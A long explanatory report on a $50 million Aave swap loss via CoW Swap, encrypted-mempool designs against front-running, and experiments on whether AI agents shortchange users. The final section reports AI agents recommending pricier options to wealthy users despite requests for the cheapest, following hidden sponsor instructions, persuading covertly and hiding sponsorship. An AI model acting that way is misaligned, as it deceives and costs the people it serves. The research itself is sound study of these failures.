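CoW's software had no check for a terrible price. *50 million USDT exchanged for 35,000 USD AAVE* (Ehsan1579, 2026) traces the trade and the code behind it. CoW counted a quote as reasonable if its output and gas cost were above zero, and a later check compared the order only with that quote. ChainSecurity's *Aave CowSwap Adapters*, an audit of the contracts that connect Aave to CoW, found no major problems, but it looked for ways to abuse the code, and a terrible price isn't one. The audit did warn that solvers had enough freedom that they were not guaranteed to follow the expected instructions.

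Accounts differ on what the user saw before signing. Web3 Is Going Great (2026) archives a statement by Martin Grabina, an Aave engineer, who put the quote at under 140 AAVE. That quote doesn't fit the signed order, because 1.21% below 140 is about 138, and the order's minimum was 325. In a second article, which *The MEV Letter* summarizes, Ehsan1579 argued that the interface showed an optimistic quote but submitted a much worse order.

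Aave reported that the interface warned of a 99.9% price impact and that its internal records show the user ticking a confirmation box on a phone. A quote of $5 million to $6 million would have produced a warning of around 90%, so if Aave is right about the warning, the interface was already using the quote of 329 AAVE. But this evidence comes from Aave's own records, and Aave has an interest in the answer.

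### The solver that won twice and did nothing

The order then went to auction, where a better price was still possible. "Solver E" won the first auction with a much better route but never submitted a transaction. It won the second auction, again submitted nothing, and then stopped bidding. According to Live Bitcoin News' *CoW Protocol Breaks Down $50M Aave v3 Trade Disaster*, the bids from "Solver B" got worse across the three auctions, and it won the last one by default. CoW's system could not detect that a solver kept winning the same order without filling it.

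In its report, CoW said it was still investigating why Solver E had failed. The route may have needed too much gas. Live Bitcoin News reports that the best quoted route needed about 20 million units, more than Ethereum allows in one transaction. If Solver E was bidding with a similar route, it was winning with a price it couldn't deliver. CoW caps the penalty for failing to settle at $20 per order, so little discourages such bids on a $50 million trade.

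Solver B traded all the USDT for 17,958 WETH in a large Uniswap pool. It then put all of the WETH into a SushiSwap pool that held 17.65 WETH and 331.63 AAVE, together worth about $73,000.

The pool formula from the first section, with a 0.3% fee, predicts the result almost exactly. The trade bought 331.31 AAVE and left a third of an AAVE token in the pool. The user received 327.24, and about four stayed in CoW's contract as surplus. By the same formula, the first 1% of the WETH alone would have bought 302 AAVE, so the other 99%, worth about $37 million, added 29.

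The SushiSwap pool got most of the attention afterwards, but the Uniswap trade was expensive too. The user paid 2,808 USDT per WETH on Uniswap, while *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* gives a Binance price of $2,083.54 the day before. At the Binance price, the user lost about $13 million on the Uniswap trade and about $37 million on the SushiSwap trade. Ehsan1579 and Rekt's *Price Impact Kills* are therefore wrong to call the Uniswap price normal. Aave's own figures, reported in Bankless' *Aave Releases $50M Swap Loss Post Mortem, Announces Changes*, also show that about $37 million was left after the Uniswap trade.

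### How much was due to the order's size?

The best quotes give a rough way to divide the loss. Whatever the user would have lost even at those prices came from trading so much at once, and the rest came from failures in quoting and execution:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| What the user sold | $50.4 million |
| What the best quotes offered | $5–6 million |
| What the user received | $36,000 |
| Loss due to size | $44–45 million |
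| Loss due to failures | $5–6 million at most |

So the order's size accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the loss. The failures may account for less than the table suggests, because the best quoted route probably couldn't have executed. Rekt reports that CoW reached the same conclusion about the route its gas limit had blocked. A smaller route that fit in one transaction might still have returned millions.

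Most of that nine-tenths of the loss was probably avoidable. The order was fill-or-kill, so a solver had to fill all of it or none. Coin Metrics' *A $50M DEX Swap With a $36K Outcome* recommends splitting orders this large across time and venues. The order amounted to roughly 3% of all AAVE in existence, so even a patient buyer would have pushed up the price, but would probably have lost only a small fraction as much. A different kind of order would have helped the user much more than a better solver, and the interface was well placed to suggest one.

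### Was it a sandwich attack?

After the trade, the SushiSwap pool held 17,975 WETH and almost no AAVE, so anyone could sell AAVE to it for far more than the market price. A bot bought 128.57 AAVE on another exchange, Bancor, and sold it to the pool for 17,930 WETH.

Coin Metrics calls this a sandwich attack and treats the Bancor purchase as the front-run. But it also reports that the bot made the purchase and the sale in a single transaction, which can't run both before and after the user's trade. Ehsan1579 checked the order of transactions in the block and found that the bot's came immediately after the user's, and that nobody had used the SushiSwap pool earlier in the block.

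The amounts confirm this. The pool's reserves at the end of the previous block give exactly the 331.31 AAVE that the solver got, so no front-runner had moved the price. The same formula then gives the bot's 17,930 WETH. This was a back-run, and the user would have received the same 327.24 AAVE without it. (One transaction did come before the user's in the block, and the check doesn't rule out that it traded in the Uniswap pool. Neither Coin Metrics nor Rekt describes a front-run there.)

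Most of the money went to Titan, the builder of the block. The ETH amounts below come from Ehsan1579 and from Antoine (2026), in *How Three Infrastructure Failures Turned a $50M Collateral Swap into $36K*. Published dollar figures vary because they use different ether prices, so the table values everything at $2,083.54:

| Recipient | Amount | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Titan, after paying the validator | 16,359 ETH | $34.1 million |
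| The bot, from the SushiSwap back-run | 4,824 ETH | $10.1 million |
| The validator that proposed the block | 568 ETH | $1.2 million |

Rekt estimates that the bot made another $2.6 million by back-running the Uniswap trade. DL News' *A crypto user accidentally swapped $50m for $37,000* puts the solver's fee at only about $340, with a surplus of $452 to be split between the solver, the user and CoW. Such small earnings make deliberate theft by the solver unlikely, unless it had an undisclosed arrangement with the bot or Titan.

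The bot paid Titan 13,088 ETH, or 73% of its proceeds, to place its transaction immediately after the user's. An order-flow auction is supposed to return this kind of payment. Under the usual 90% rule, it would have returned about $24.5 million, far more than was lost to failures in execution. The refund would probably have gone first to the solver, which had sent the transaction, so whether the user received it would have depended on CoW's rules.

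### Did the order leak?

CoW suspected that the transaction had leaked. The solver sent it through a private channel, but the block explorer Etherscan labeled it "confirmed within 30 seconds". According to CoW, this label appears only when a transaction was visible in the public mempool before it reached a block. CoW thought a leak had probably made the back-runs possible.

Any leak was probably limited, because Titan paid the validator only about 3% of what it received. If rival builders had also received the user's trade and the bots' back-runs, they could have bid millions for the block, and Titan would have had to outbid them. They probably lacked one or the other. The trade may have leaked too late for them to use, or the bots may have sent their back-runs only to Titan. A bot could also have learned about the trade from a builder or an auction without any public leak.

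A leak explains almost none of this user's loss, but it would matter a great deal for the next user, whose trade might be front-run.

### What changed afterwards

Aave blamed the loss on an illiquid market and stressed that the user had accepted the warning. CoW also pointed to the warning and the lack of liquidity, but it listed its own failures and wrote that "technically correct is not the ceiling we should be building toward". CoW's account is more useful, although the user would have lost most of the money even without CoW's failures.

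CoW removed the old gas limit. Aave announced Aave Shield, which blocks any swap with a price impact above 25% unless the user turns the protection off in the settings. This would have stopped the March order even with the best quotes. But a 24% loss on the same order, about $12 million, would still get through. An additional limit in dollars would block such a loss.

Such blocks already existed. Until December 2025, Aave's interface used a different trading service and, according to Marc Zeller, blocked trades with more than about 30% slippage. Zeller wasn't a neutral witness, because the group he ran had just announced that it was leaving Aave after a dispute. But Rekt also describes a screenshot in which LlamaSwap, a free trading tool, blocked the same $50 million trade. Documentation from Cosmos, a network of blockchains, recommends that apps keep a safeguard switched on that rejects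 routes losing more than 10%.

Aave's founder, Kulechov (2026), offered to return $600,000 in fees, a figure Aave later corrected to $110,368. The user hadn't accepted the offer when DL News reported on it the following week. CoW's best-price audit probably couldn't recover anything, because it looks for routes through ordinary pools, which generally don't trade Aave's deposit tokens.

Aave and CoW Swap continued to work together. EconoTimes' *Aave Pro Lets Borrowers Change the Asset Owed on V4 Loans* reports that in November 2026 CoW Swap was executing the trades for a new Aave service that lets borrowers change which token they owe.

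Similar losses continued elsewhere in the market. In July 2026, a trade of about $2 million of ether returned tokens worth about $14,500, or 0.7% of its value, compared with 0.07% in March. A 25% limit would have blocked both trades. Aave Shield protects only people who trade through Aave's interface, so every other app has to add its own limit.

### What does a checkbox show about consent?

Kulechov argued in defense that the trade couldn't proceed without the user "explicitly accepting the risk". Antoine quotes the box as reading "I confirm the swap with a potential 100% value loss". The warning is blunt, and it's reasonable to expect somebody moving $50 million to read it.

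But the warning describes the loss as a risk, when it was practically certain. The quote had already set the result at about 329 AAVE, and the market was unlikely to improve it much. People often click through vague warnings, especially on a phone. "You will pay $50.4 million and receive about $36,000" would have been just as short and much harder to misread.

The signature shows that whoever held the key authorized a trade for at least 324.95 AAVE, but not that this person knew what that amount was worth or that CoW had rejected quotes over a hundred times better. Even if the user knowingly accepted a bad price, that doesn't mean they accepted the failures that produced it, which they had no way to see.

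DL News quotes Ehsan1579 as saying after the incident that "the user owns none of this failure". That goes too far if the warning appeared as Aave describes, because the user could have avoided the whole loss by cancelling. But almost nobody would knowingly make this trade, so the order was strong evidence of a mistake. Both Aave's and CoW's software had the figures needed to detect the mistake, but because of the warning, they treated the order as permission to proceed.

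Antoine describes speculation that the owner really did consent and lost the money on purpose, to turn funds of unclear origin into clean trading profits. The evidence concerns where the wallet's money came from and how odd the trade looked, but none of it connects the owner to the bot or to Titan. Without such a connection, the owner would just have given $50 million away, so a mistake is much more likely.

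CoW's best argument against blocking trades is that somebody may need to sell at a terrible price, for example when a token that is supposed to hold its value is collapsing. Letting users turn off the block mostly solves this problem, though it would still delay them in an emergency. Turning off the block is also better evidence of consent than ticking a box while confirming a swap, because it is a separate decision rather than part of a routine.

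The block also helps because most people leave defaults alone, as Uniswap's change to its slippage setting showed. Aave could test how much it helps by counting how many users turn it off after it stops a trade, and how many cancel or place a smaller order. If most cancel, many of those who used to tick the box probably hadn't understood what they were accepting.

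## Can encryption keep an order secret until it is filled?

An order sent through a private channel stays secret only while everyone who handles it behaves well. Encryption could make the order unreadable until it is too late for anyone to trade ahead of it. The user can encrypt the order and reveal it later, a committee can hold the key, or the builder can run its program on a chip that hides the data from the builder.

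### Sealing a trade and opening it later

Under commit-reveal, the user commits to a message before showing it. Canidio and Danos (2023), in *Commitment Against Front-Running Attacks*, study a version that a smart contract can enforce without any third party:

1. The user combines the message with the address that will later send it, computes the hash of both, and sends the contract only the hash.
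2. Once the hash is in a block, the user sends the message itself from that address.
3. The contract recomputes the hash and acts on the message only if it received the same hash earlier.

Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the message. (If only a few messages are possible, the user also has to mix in a random number, or an attacker could hash every candidate until one matched.) Copying the opened message doesn't work either, because the hash includes the user's address. An attacker has to commit to a guess in advance, wait to see what the user opens, and go ahead only if the guess was good. Canidio and Danos prove that front-running disappears if

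π ≤ c / β

Here π is what the attacker expects to earn from its best guess when the time comes to open it, c is the cost of sending a commitment, and β is the value of a dollar that arrives one block later.

Suppose a contract pays $1,000 to the first person who sends the answer to a puzzle. An attacker who copies the answer from the mempool gets ahead of the user half the time and pays $20 to try, so it expects to make $480. Under commit-reveal, it first has to pay $1 to commit to an answer. If there are 1,000 equally likely answers, a guess is worth 48 cents, less than the $1 commitment, so the attacker doesn't try. If the attacker has narrowed the answer to three possibilities, each guess is worth $160, so it commits to all three. Canidio and Danos would call this attacker a legitimate competitor, because guessing would have paid even without seeing the user's message.

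An ordinary swap looks more like the case with three answers. In a busy pool, an attacker can commit to one purchase and one sale, then open whichever fits the user's trade. The sandwich in the earlier example earned 140 USDC before gas, which would pay for many commitments. Canidio and Danos say their analysis extends to sandwich attacks, but they don't estimate how easily an attacker could guess the user's trade. The protocol suits secrets with many possible values, such as the name somebody wants to register. The Ethereum Name Service, which sells readable names for Ethereum addresses, uses a similar scheme.

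The user doesn't have to trust anyone with the secret, but pays for two messages and waits at least one block, during which the price can move. If the opened message waits too long in the mempool, an attacker may have time to commit and open a copy. Separate periods for committing and opening reduce this risk but make the user wait longer. The basic version also reveals the user's address, the contract and the time of the commitment. Canidio and Danos describe a variant that hides the address and the contract by storing the hash in a separate contract, which the user creates from a new address.

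### Giving the key to a committee

With threshold encryption, the user sends one message and a committee opens it. zkSecurity's *Encrypted Mempools* describes the usual steps:

1. The committee members jointly create a public key. Each holds a share of the matching private key, and nobody holds all of it.
2. The user encrypts the transaction with the public key and submits it.
3. Validators fix the order of the encrypted transactions without reading them.
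4. The members release their shares. Once enough shares are available, the network decrypts the transactions and executes them in that order.

The user has to trust that too few committee members will collude to decrypt the order early, and that enough will be online to decrypt it on time. Members who pooled their key shares in private would leave no trace on the ledger.

Shutter, the oldest live system, has run on Gnosis Chain, a smaller blockchain related to Ethereum, since 2024. Decryption requires any four of its seven committee members. Brainbot (2025), a company that works on Shutter, reported that only five of the seven were active that September, so two more failures would have stopped decryption.

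*Shutterized Optimism*, a report by Shutter's developers, measured the delay on Gnosis Chain. Most decryption keys arrived just over a second after the event that triggered them, and nearly all within three seconds. Almost all of this was network delay, since decrypting a transaction took less than a millisecond.

Aptos, a blockchain whose validators act as the committee, also offers encrypted transactions on its main network. *TrX* (Fernando, Policharla and colleagues, 2025) reports that the design behind them added 27 milliseconds of delay, or 14%, in tests. Three of the paper's four authors work for Aptos Labs. Encrypted transactions also cost more. In an example from Aptos's *Encrypted Pending Transactions*, a simple transfer costs 15,000 Octas (the smallest unit of Aptos's currency) unencrypted and 105,000 encrypted. Part of the surcharge is fixed, so by the same formula a transaction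 that uses 5,000 units of gas would cost only about twice as much encrypted as unencrypted.

Observers can still see an encrypted order's sender, fee settings, expiry time and approximate size. If a bot always trades the same pair, they can infer most of its plan from its address alone.

A committee can also expose a trade while following the protocol. zkSecurity, which has audited Aptos's system, describes a block producer that fills a block with transactions that use a lot of gas and puts the target last. The committee decrypts everything, but the block runs out of room before the target executes. If the network lets the user's transaction try again in a later block, anyone can trade ahead of it, because it is now public. A safe design has to make every decrypted transaction either execute or fail permanently.

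### Ethereum's proposals

Ethereum itself has no encrypted mempool. *EIP-8105* (Luhn, 2025) proposes one in which anyone could register as a key provider, using a committee, trusted hardware or some other method. Encrypted trades would go at the end of a block. Their key providers would then publish the keys, and the trades would execute at the start of the next block, 12 seconds later. The fee, gas limit and paying address would stay readable so that the builder could be sure of payment.

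A key provider could expose the trade by releasing the key early, or leave the user paying for a trade that never happened by releasing it late. The user also has to trust the key providers for earlier trades in the same block, because one of them could wait for the other keys before deciding whether to publish its own, and that choice would change the price that later trades get. Luhn leaves penalties for such behavior to private arrangements.

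The team behind EIP-8105 has stopped promoting it for Hegotá, a planned Ethereum upgrade, and now supports a competing proposal called LUCID. In LUCID, the user publishes an encrypted trade along with a commitment to the key, and the next block must execute the trade if the key appears in time. The user can publish the key personally, so they don't need to trust a committee.

But the sender can also withhold the key. Herold (2026), in *A Criticism of LUCID and Encryption-Scheme-Agnostic Encrypted Mempool Designs*, considers this the design's biggest weakness. An attacker who suspects that a user is buying ETH can place an encrypted purchase just ahead of the user's order and release the key only if the guess was right. Commit-reveal has the same problem. Ordinary traders also have reason to withhold keys. In an example from *Hybrid Encrypted Mempools*, ETH trades at 4,500 USDC and traders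 submit encrypted arbitrage trades for every price from 4,400 to 4,590 in steps of 10. At the last moment, they release the keys only for the profitable trades.

LUCID charges a penalty for unopened trades and lets users limit how many encrypted trades come before theirs. Herold argues that this makes the attack more expensive without preventing it, and that most users couldn't choose the right settings. Wallets would choose for them, and might favor a key service that paid the wallet.

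A committee could take the choice away from the sender, but developers want encryption that a quantum computer could not break, and Herold knows of no committee scheme of this kind that is both secure and efficient enough. To get around this, a participant in the forum discussion *EIP-8184* suggests having the sender split an ordinary key into shares, encrypt one for each committee member, and give up the right to publish the key alone. This looks promising, but members could again collude or sell their shares.

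In the same thread, LUCID's developers write that after months of meetings they had found no convincing way to remove the sender's choice. The work is also at an early stage. According to *Encrypt The Mempool #5, June 10, 2026*, the group was still looking for a developer to help write the specification for the part of the software that validators use to agree on blocks. An encrypted mempool is therefore unlikely to arrive on Ethereum's main network soon.

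### Builders that can't read their own orders

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. A builder can use one as follows:

1. The operator starts a published block-building program inside the TEE.
2. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program.
3. The sender checks the attestation and encrypts the trade with a key that only the program can use.
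4. The program decrypts the trade, puts it in a block and sends the block to a relay.

This should add little delay, because the user sends one message and no committee has to respond. It is also already widely used. BuilderNet, which Flashbots launched with Nethermind and the large builder Beaverbuild, runs inside TEEs. Its operators all run the same program and share every transaction rather than compete, according to Flashbots' answers in *Questions about BuilderNet Block‑Building, Refund Rule, and TEE Guarantees*. The program bases refunds on how much less the block would be worth without each transaction. Coin Metrics' *Transaction Priority & Block Building on Ethereum* lists BuilderNet and Titan as the only builders whose blocks had brought validators more than 500 ETH in a single day of 2026.

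Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer, the published program and the operator, who has physical access to the machine. TEE.fail, a physical attack on this kind of hardware, showed that it doesn't reliably keep out someone who can open the machine. In October 2025, Flashbots responded with a post calling the attack "bullish for BuilderNet" because it would lead to stronger protection, which is possible. Herold calls the security record of TEEs questionable.

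Even a perfect TEE doesn't hide when an encrypted message arrives, how long it is or which internet address sent it. Flashbots is developing Flashnet, which The MEV Letter describes as an anonymous broadcast protocol. It could hide where a message came from.

### How much can leak before an attack pays?

*How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?* (Lin, Li and Lai, 2026) calculates what an attacker can earn from a partial leak. In its model, the pool charges no fee, and the attacker knows the pool, the direction of the trade and the slippage tolerance, but only a range for the trade's size.

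They find that only the smallest trade in the range limits how much the attacker can safely buy first. A given front-run worsens the price proportionally more for a small trade than for a large one, so if the smallest possible trade still goes through, every larger one does too. The attacker can therefore guarantee, before costs, the gain that Heimbach and Wattenhofer's formula gives for the smallest possible trade. In the earlier pool, with a tolerance of 1%, an attacker that knows only that the user is spending *at least* 20,000 USDC can guarantee a gain of 202 USDC, as much as it made when it knew the exact amount.

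If nothing leaks about the size, the attacker has no guaranteed profit, but the user is only partly protected. In the same model, the attacker can still buy 10,076 USDC of ETH first without causing a trade of any size to fail. If the user then spends 20,000 USDC, the attacker makes 201 USDC instead of 202. A 100 USDC trade would earn it only about 1 USDC, less than the $1.22 of gas in the March 2026 example. The attacker's decision therefore depends on whether it expects enough large trades to cover its losses on small ones. Pool fees would make it more cautious.

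Hiding whether an order buys or sells works much better. Lin and colleagues show that no single trade, chosen in advance, can front-run both a purchase and a sale. This protection holds only if the attacker cannot back out of the trade it chose. Under commit-reveal or LUCID, the attacker can defeat it by preparing a trade in each direction and opening only one.

None of these methods removes the arbitrage available after the trade. Lin and colleagues put its value at up to q² / (X + q), where q is the size of the trade and X is the pool's reserve of the token the user pays in. This gives the same 198 USDC as the back-run in the earlier example. An order-flow auction can return much of that to the user. Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *SoK: Encrypted Mempools Through the MEV Lens*, warns that ordering trades blindly rules out such auctions within the same block, so users would lose their refunds.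 Passerat-Palmbach works for Flashbots, which runs one of these auctions, but the objection is sound. For a user whose trade is too small to sandwich, full encryption could be worse than an auction that reveals very little.

### A solver has to read the order

A validator can place an encrypted transaction in a block knowing only its fee and gas limit, but a solver needs to know what the user wants to trade. In the earlier auction, solver A could offer 19,843 USDC for 10 ETH only because it knew the tokens, the direction and the amount. If the intent stays encrypted until its place in the block is fixed, solvers have no time to look for a route, but if a committee decrypts it sooner, every solver can read it before the trade happens.

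A typical auction has 10 to 25 solvers, so 9 to 24 losing bidders learn about a trade before it happens. IPTF, an Ethereum group that works on privacy for institutions, calls front-running and leaked strategies "the price of permissionless solver competition". It suggests admitting only approved solvers, or encrypting intents and holding a sealed-bid auction before the intents are revealed. Approved solvers can still misuse what they read, and fewer of them compete. Sealed bids hide solvers' offers from one another, but a solver needs some information about the order to make a sensible offer.

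Giving solvers only part of that information can cost the user more than a sandwich attack would. Suppose solvers know only that a user is selling up to 100 ETH, and they must offer one price for any amount. A solver that relies on the example pool can't safely offer more than 1,818 USDC per ETH, the pool's average price for the full 100. A user selling 10 ETH would then get 18,182 USDC, compared with 19,802 from the pool directly. Solvers could instead submit a list of prices for different amounts, covering both buying and selling if the user also hides the direction. They would then have to honor those prices until the user revealed the order, and would charge for the risk that the market moved in the meantime.

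Solvers could also run their programs inside TEEs, where the programs could read the full order without revealing it to their owners. This would work best for a program that only searches public pools, since a copy of the ledger inside the TEE contains everything it needs. It is harder for solvers that depend on market makers, because a market maker learns about the order when asked for a price on 10 ETH. The program could disguise the real request by asking about several amounts and tokens at once, but market makers may not want to give firm quotes for trades that mostly won't happen.

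An attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it keeps the order secret. The program could leak the order by encoding it in the last digits of its bid. Publishing the code would let others check for this, but solvers compete on their code and have good reason to keep it secret. Even if the program leaks nothing, its bid could leave part of the surplus to the solver, so the user would still depend on a rival making a better offer.

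## Do AI agents shortchange the people they act for?

A solver gets an order that specifies the tokens, the amount and a limit price. An AI agent, an AI system that acts for someone, usually gets a looser request in ordinary language, such as "find me a flight to Chicago", and sometimes access to the person's email. No public ledger records what the agent does, so nearly all the evidence comes from experiments, mostly with language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

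An AI agent can fail its user because it is bad at the job, because it makes choices against the user's interest, or because outsiders exploit it. The bad result can look the same to the user in all three cases, but a more skilled model would reliably fix only the first.

### Weaker AI agents get worse deals

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment from December 2025 in which 69 of the company's employees let its AI model, Claude, buy and sell belongings for them. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what price. The AI agents then bargained with one another on Slack, a workplace chat service, without checking back with anyone.

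Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, represented everybody. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning people exchanged the goods afterwards. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The same items were on sale in all four markets, so Anthropic could compare what each model got for them:

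| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price of the same item (44 items) | +$3.64 | 0.011 |
| Sale price, estimated from all 782 deals | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Purchase price, estimated from all 782 deals | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |

These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Instructions mattered much less than the model. People who asked for aggressive bargaining did not get significantly better prices.

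Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Opus represented 28 people in one mixed market, and Haiku represented the same people in the other. When they ranked the results, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. They saw the results of all four markets side by side, which an ordinary customer never would.

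This is decent evidence that the disadvantage was hard to see, but 28 people are too few to show that nobody noticed. The 17 to 11 split is consistent with anywhere from about 40% to almost 80% of people preferring Opus.

Haiku was worse at bargaining, and nothing suggests that it favored the other side. Anthropic has since released newer models, so the dollar figures are out of date, though people with weaker models will probably still get worse deals. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues, so the experiment can't show how an AI agent would do against a company that is trying to profit from it.

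Microsoft researchers found a different weakness, a tendency to take the first offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents ordered meals or hired contractors for invented customers, and other AI agents represented the businesses. A customer's gain was the value of the purchase minus its price, and an unsuitable purchase had no value.

When the search tool returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. In a separate test with an ordinary keyword search, increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

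Every model chose the first proposal it received between 60% and 100% of the time. This costs the customer money only if a later proposal would have been better, but it gives businesses more reason to answer quickly than to offer a good price. A Dutch auction that starts too low also rewards speed over price. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of how sellers can influence AI shoppers, also reports a strong bias toward whatever comes first.

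Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to mistakes rather than misaligned incentives. Their businesses and customers were synthetic and didn't learn from experience, so the percentages are weak evidence of what real customers would lose.

### More expensive recommendations for richer users

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested whether AI agents recommend more expensive options to users who seem wealthy. They ran about 325,000 trials with 13 models, covering flights, health insurance and PhD programs. The 32 invented users were all called Alex and differed in five traits, including finances, employment and health. In some trials the AI agent could look these traits up, and in others it could read the user's emails. It then recommended five of 200 options. The researchers measured

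gap = average price recommended to wealthy users − average price recommended to poorer users

The table shows the gaps when the AI agent could look up every trait. They are averages over four kinds of request: no stated preference, the cheapest option, the best quality, and a price cap. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the gap divided by the standard deviation of prices, averaged over the three kinds of purchase:

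| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $145 | – | 0.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $141 | $158 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $138 | $195 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $112 | – | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | 0.33 |
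| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-mini | $74 | $124 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | 0.16 |

(The dashes mark cases where the model invented options or prices too often for a reliable result. Effect sizes leave out such cases.)

A gap between the fares recommended to wealthy and poorer users doesn't by itself show that the AI agent acted against the user, because a rich traveler who states no preference may well be glad of a business-class seat. A request for the cheapest flight is a much better test, because the user's wealth shouldn't affect the answer. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, a gap of $208. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8.

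Opus 4.8 has the largest gap in the table, but most of it must come from ambiguous requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the oldest of the three Gemini models, did far worse at following a clear instruction. Even $20 is hard to justify to someone who asked for the cheapest flight, and the models rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else. But the measure averages five recommendations, so it doesn't show which ticket the agent would have bought.

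A price cap of $200 brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cap worked roughly like a limit price on a swap, except that no contract enforced it.

Hiding the user's finances also worked, reducing every model's flight gap to $17 or less. Hiding other traits didn't work, and GPT-5.5's insurance gap rose from $122 to $171 a month when the researchers hid employment. Partial access to email could also be worse than full access. Opus 4.8's flight gap was $248 after it read two emails and $59 when it could read the whole inbox. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that models open the financial emails first, and that the rest of the inbox then dilutes that information.

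The users, emails and prices were all synthetic, and each trial was a single request. No prompt told the AI agents to ignore wealth, so the study didn't test whether such an instruction would help. The AI agents earned nothing from a more expensive ticket, unlike a solver that keeps part of the surplus or a wallet that earns refunds on high fees. A sponsor gives the company behind an AI agent a similar financial incentive.

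### When the assistant has a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants. In hidden instructions, the company asked each model to favor certain airlines, which paid the company a commission, but left the final choice to the model. The user asked for a recommendation, and the sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the alternative.

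Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

In another version, the instructions also gave the size of the commission and the user's wealth. Most models responded to what the extra cost would mean for the user, but less consistently to what the company would earn. They seem to have favored the sponsor, to varying degrees, more because they were instructed to than because they were pursuing the commission as a solver would.

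Telling the model to act only in the customer's interest helped in many cases. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often in almost every case, whichever side the instruction favored, and often did so over 90% of the time.

When a user asked to book a particular flight that wasn't sponsored, every model sometimes brought up a sponsored one. On average, the models then left out the sponsorship 65% of the time and the price 21% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 never described the sponsored flight more favorably than the one the user wanted, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights themselves. (They used another model, GPT-4o, to judge the answers, so some of these percentages may be off.)

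The experiment shows what models would do if a company gave them such instructions, but not that any company does. A user who knows to ask for a table may also be able to counter the instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test on 12 models and added a user prompt of about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) that asked for one. The prompt cut the sponsored rate by a factor of 47 in open models and to zero in every OpenAI model. A table puts the prices next to each other, which probably makes a bad recommendation harder to give.

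These tests used invented customers. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose a real e-book, which they could keep. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random and treated them as sponsored. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models. Detection in the table is the share of books a participant named as promoted that really were, with zero for anyone who noticed nothing:

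| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Higher place in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First place in the chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placement alone had little effect, but persuasion nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The labels and the warning had no statistically significant effect on that share.

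It's much less clear that anyone lost out. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, those books were no worse on average than the others. Participants could swap their book for $1, and 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) rightly warns against treating a change in what people pick as a measure of how much they benefit. The harm would be clearer if the sponsor's product were worse or more expensive, as in the flight test.

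Companies already show ads in AI assistants, but their official ad formats differ from those in the experiments. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), platforms mostly describe ads that are clearly labeled, and ChatGPT may show them below the response for some users. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that most research on AI shopping tests models directly, with queries that researchers wrote, rather than through the apps that consumers use.

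Ads can also reach an AI agent through the tools it calls, such as a service that searches for products. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) checked 101,363 openly accessible tool servers in November 2026 and found evidence of ads on 579, or 0.57%. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads collected were explicitly labeled as sponsored, and 64.9% of the links concealed where they led.

The missing labels matter because an AI agent can't discount an ad that it has no way to recognize. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that AI shopping agents counted a sponsored label against a product and a platform endorsement in its favor.

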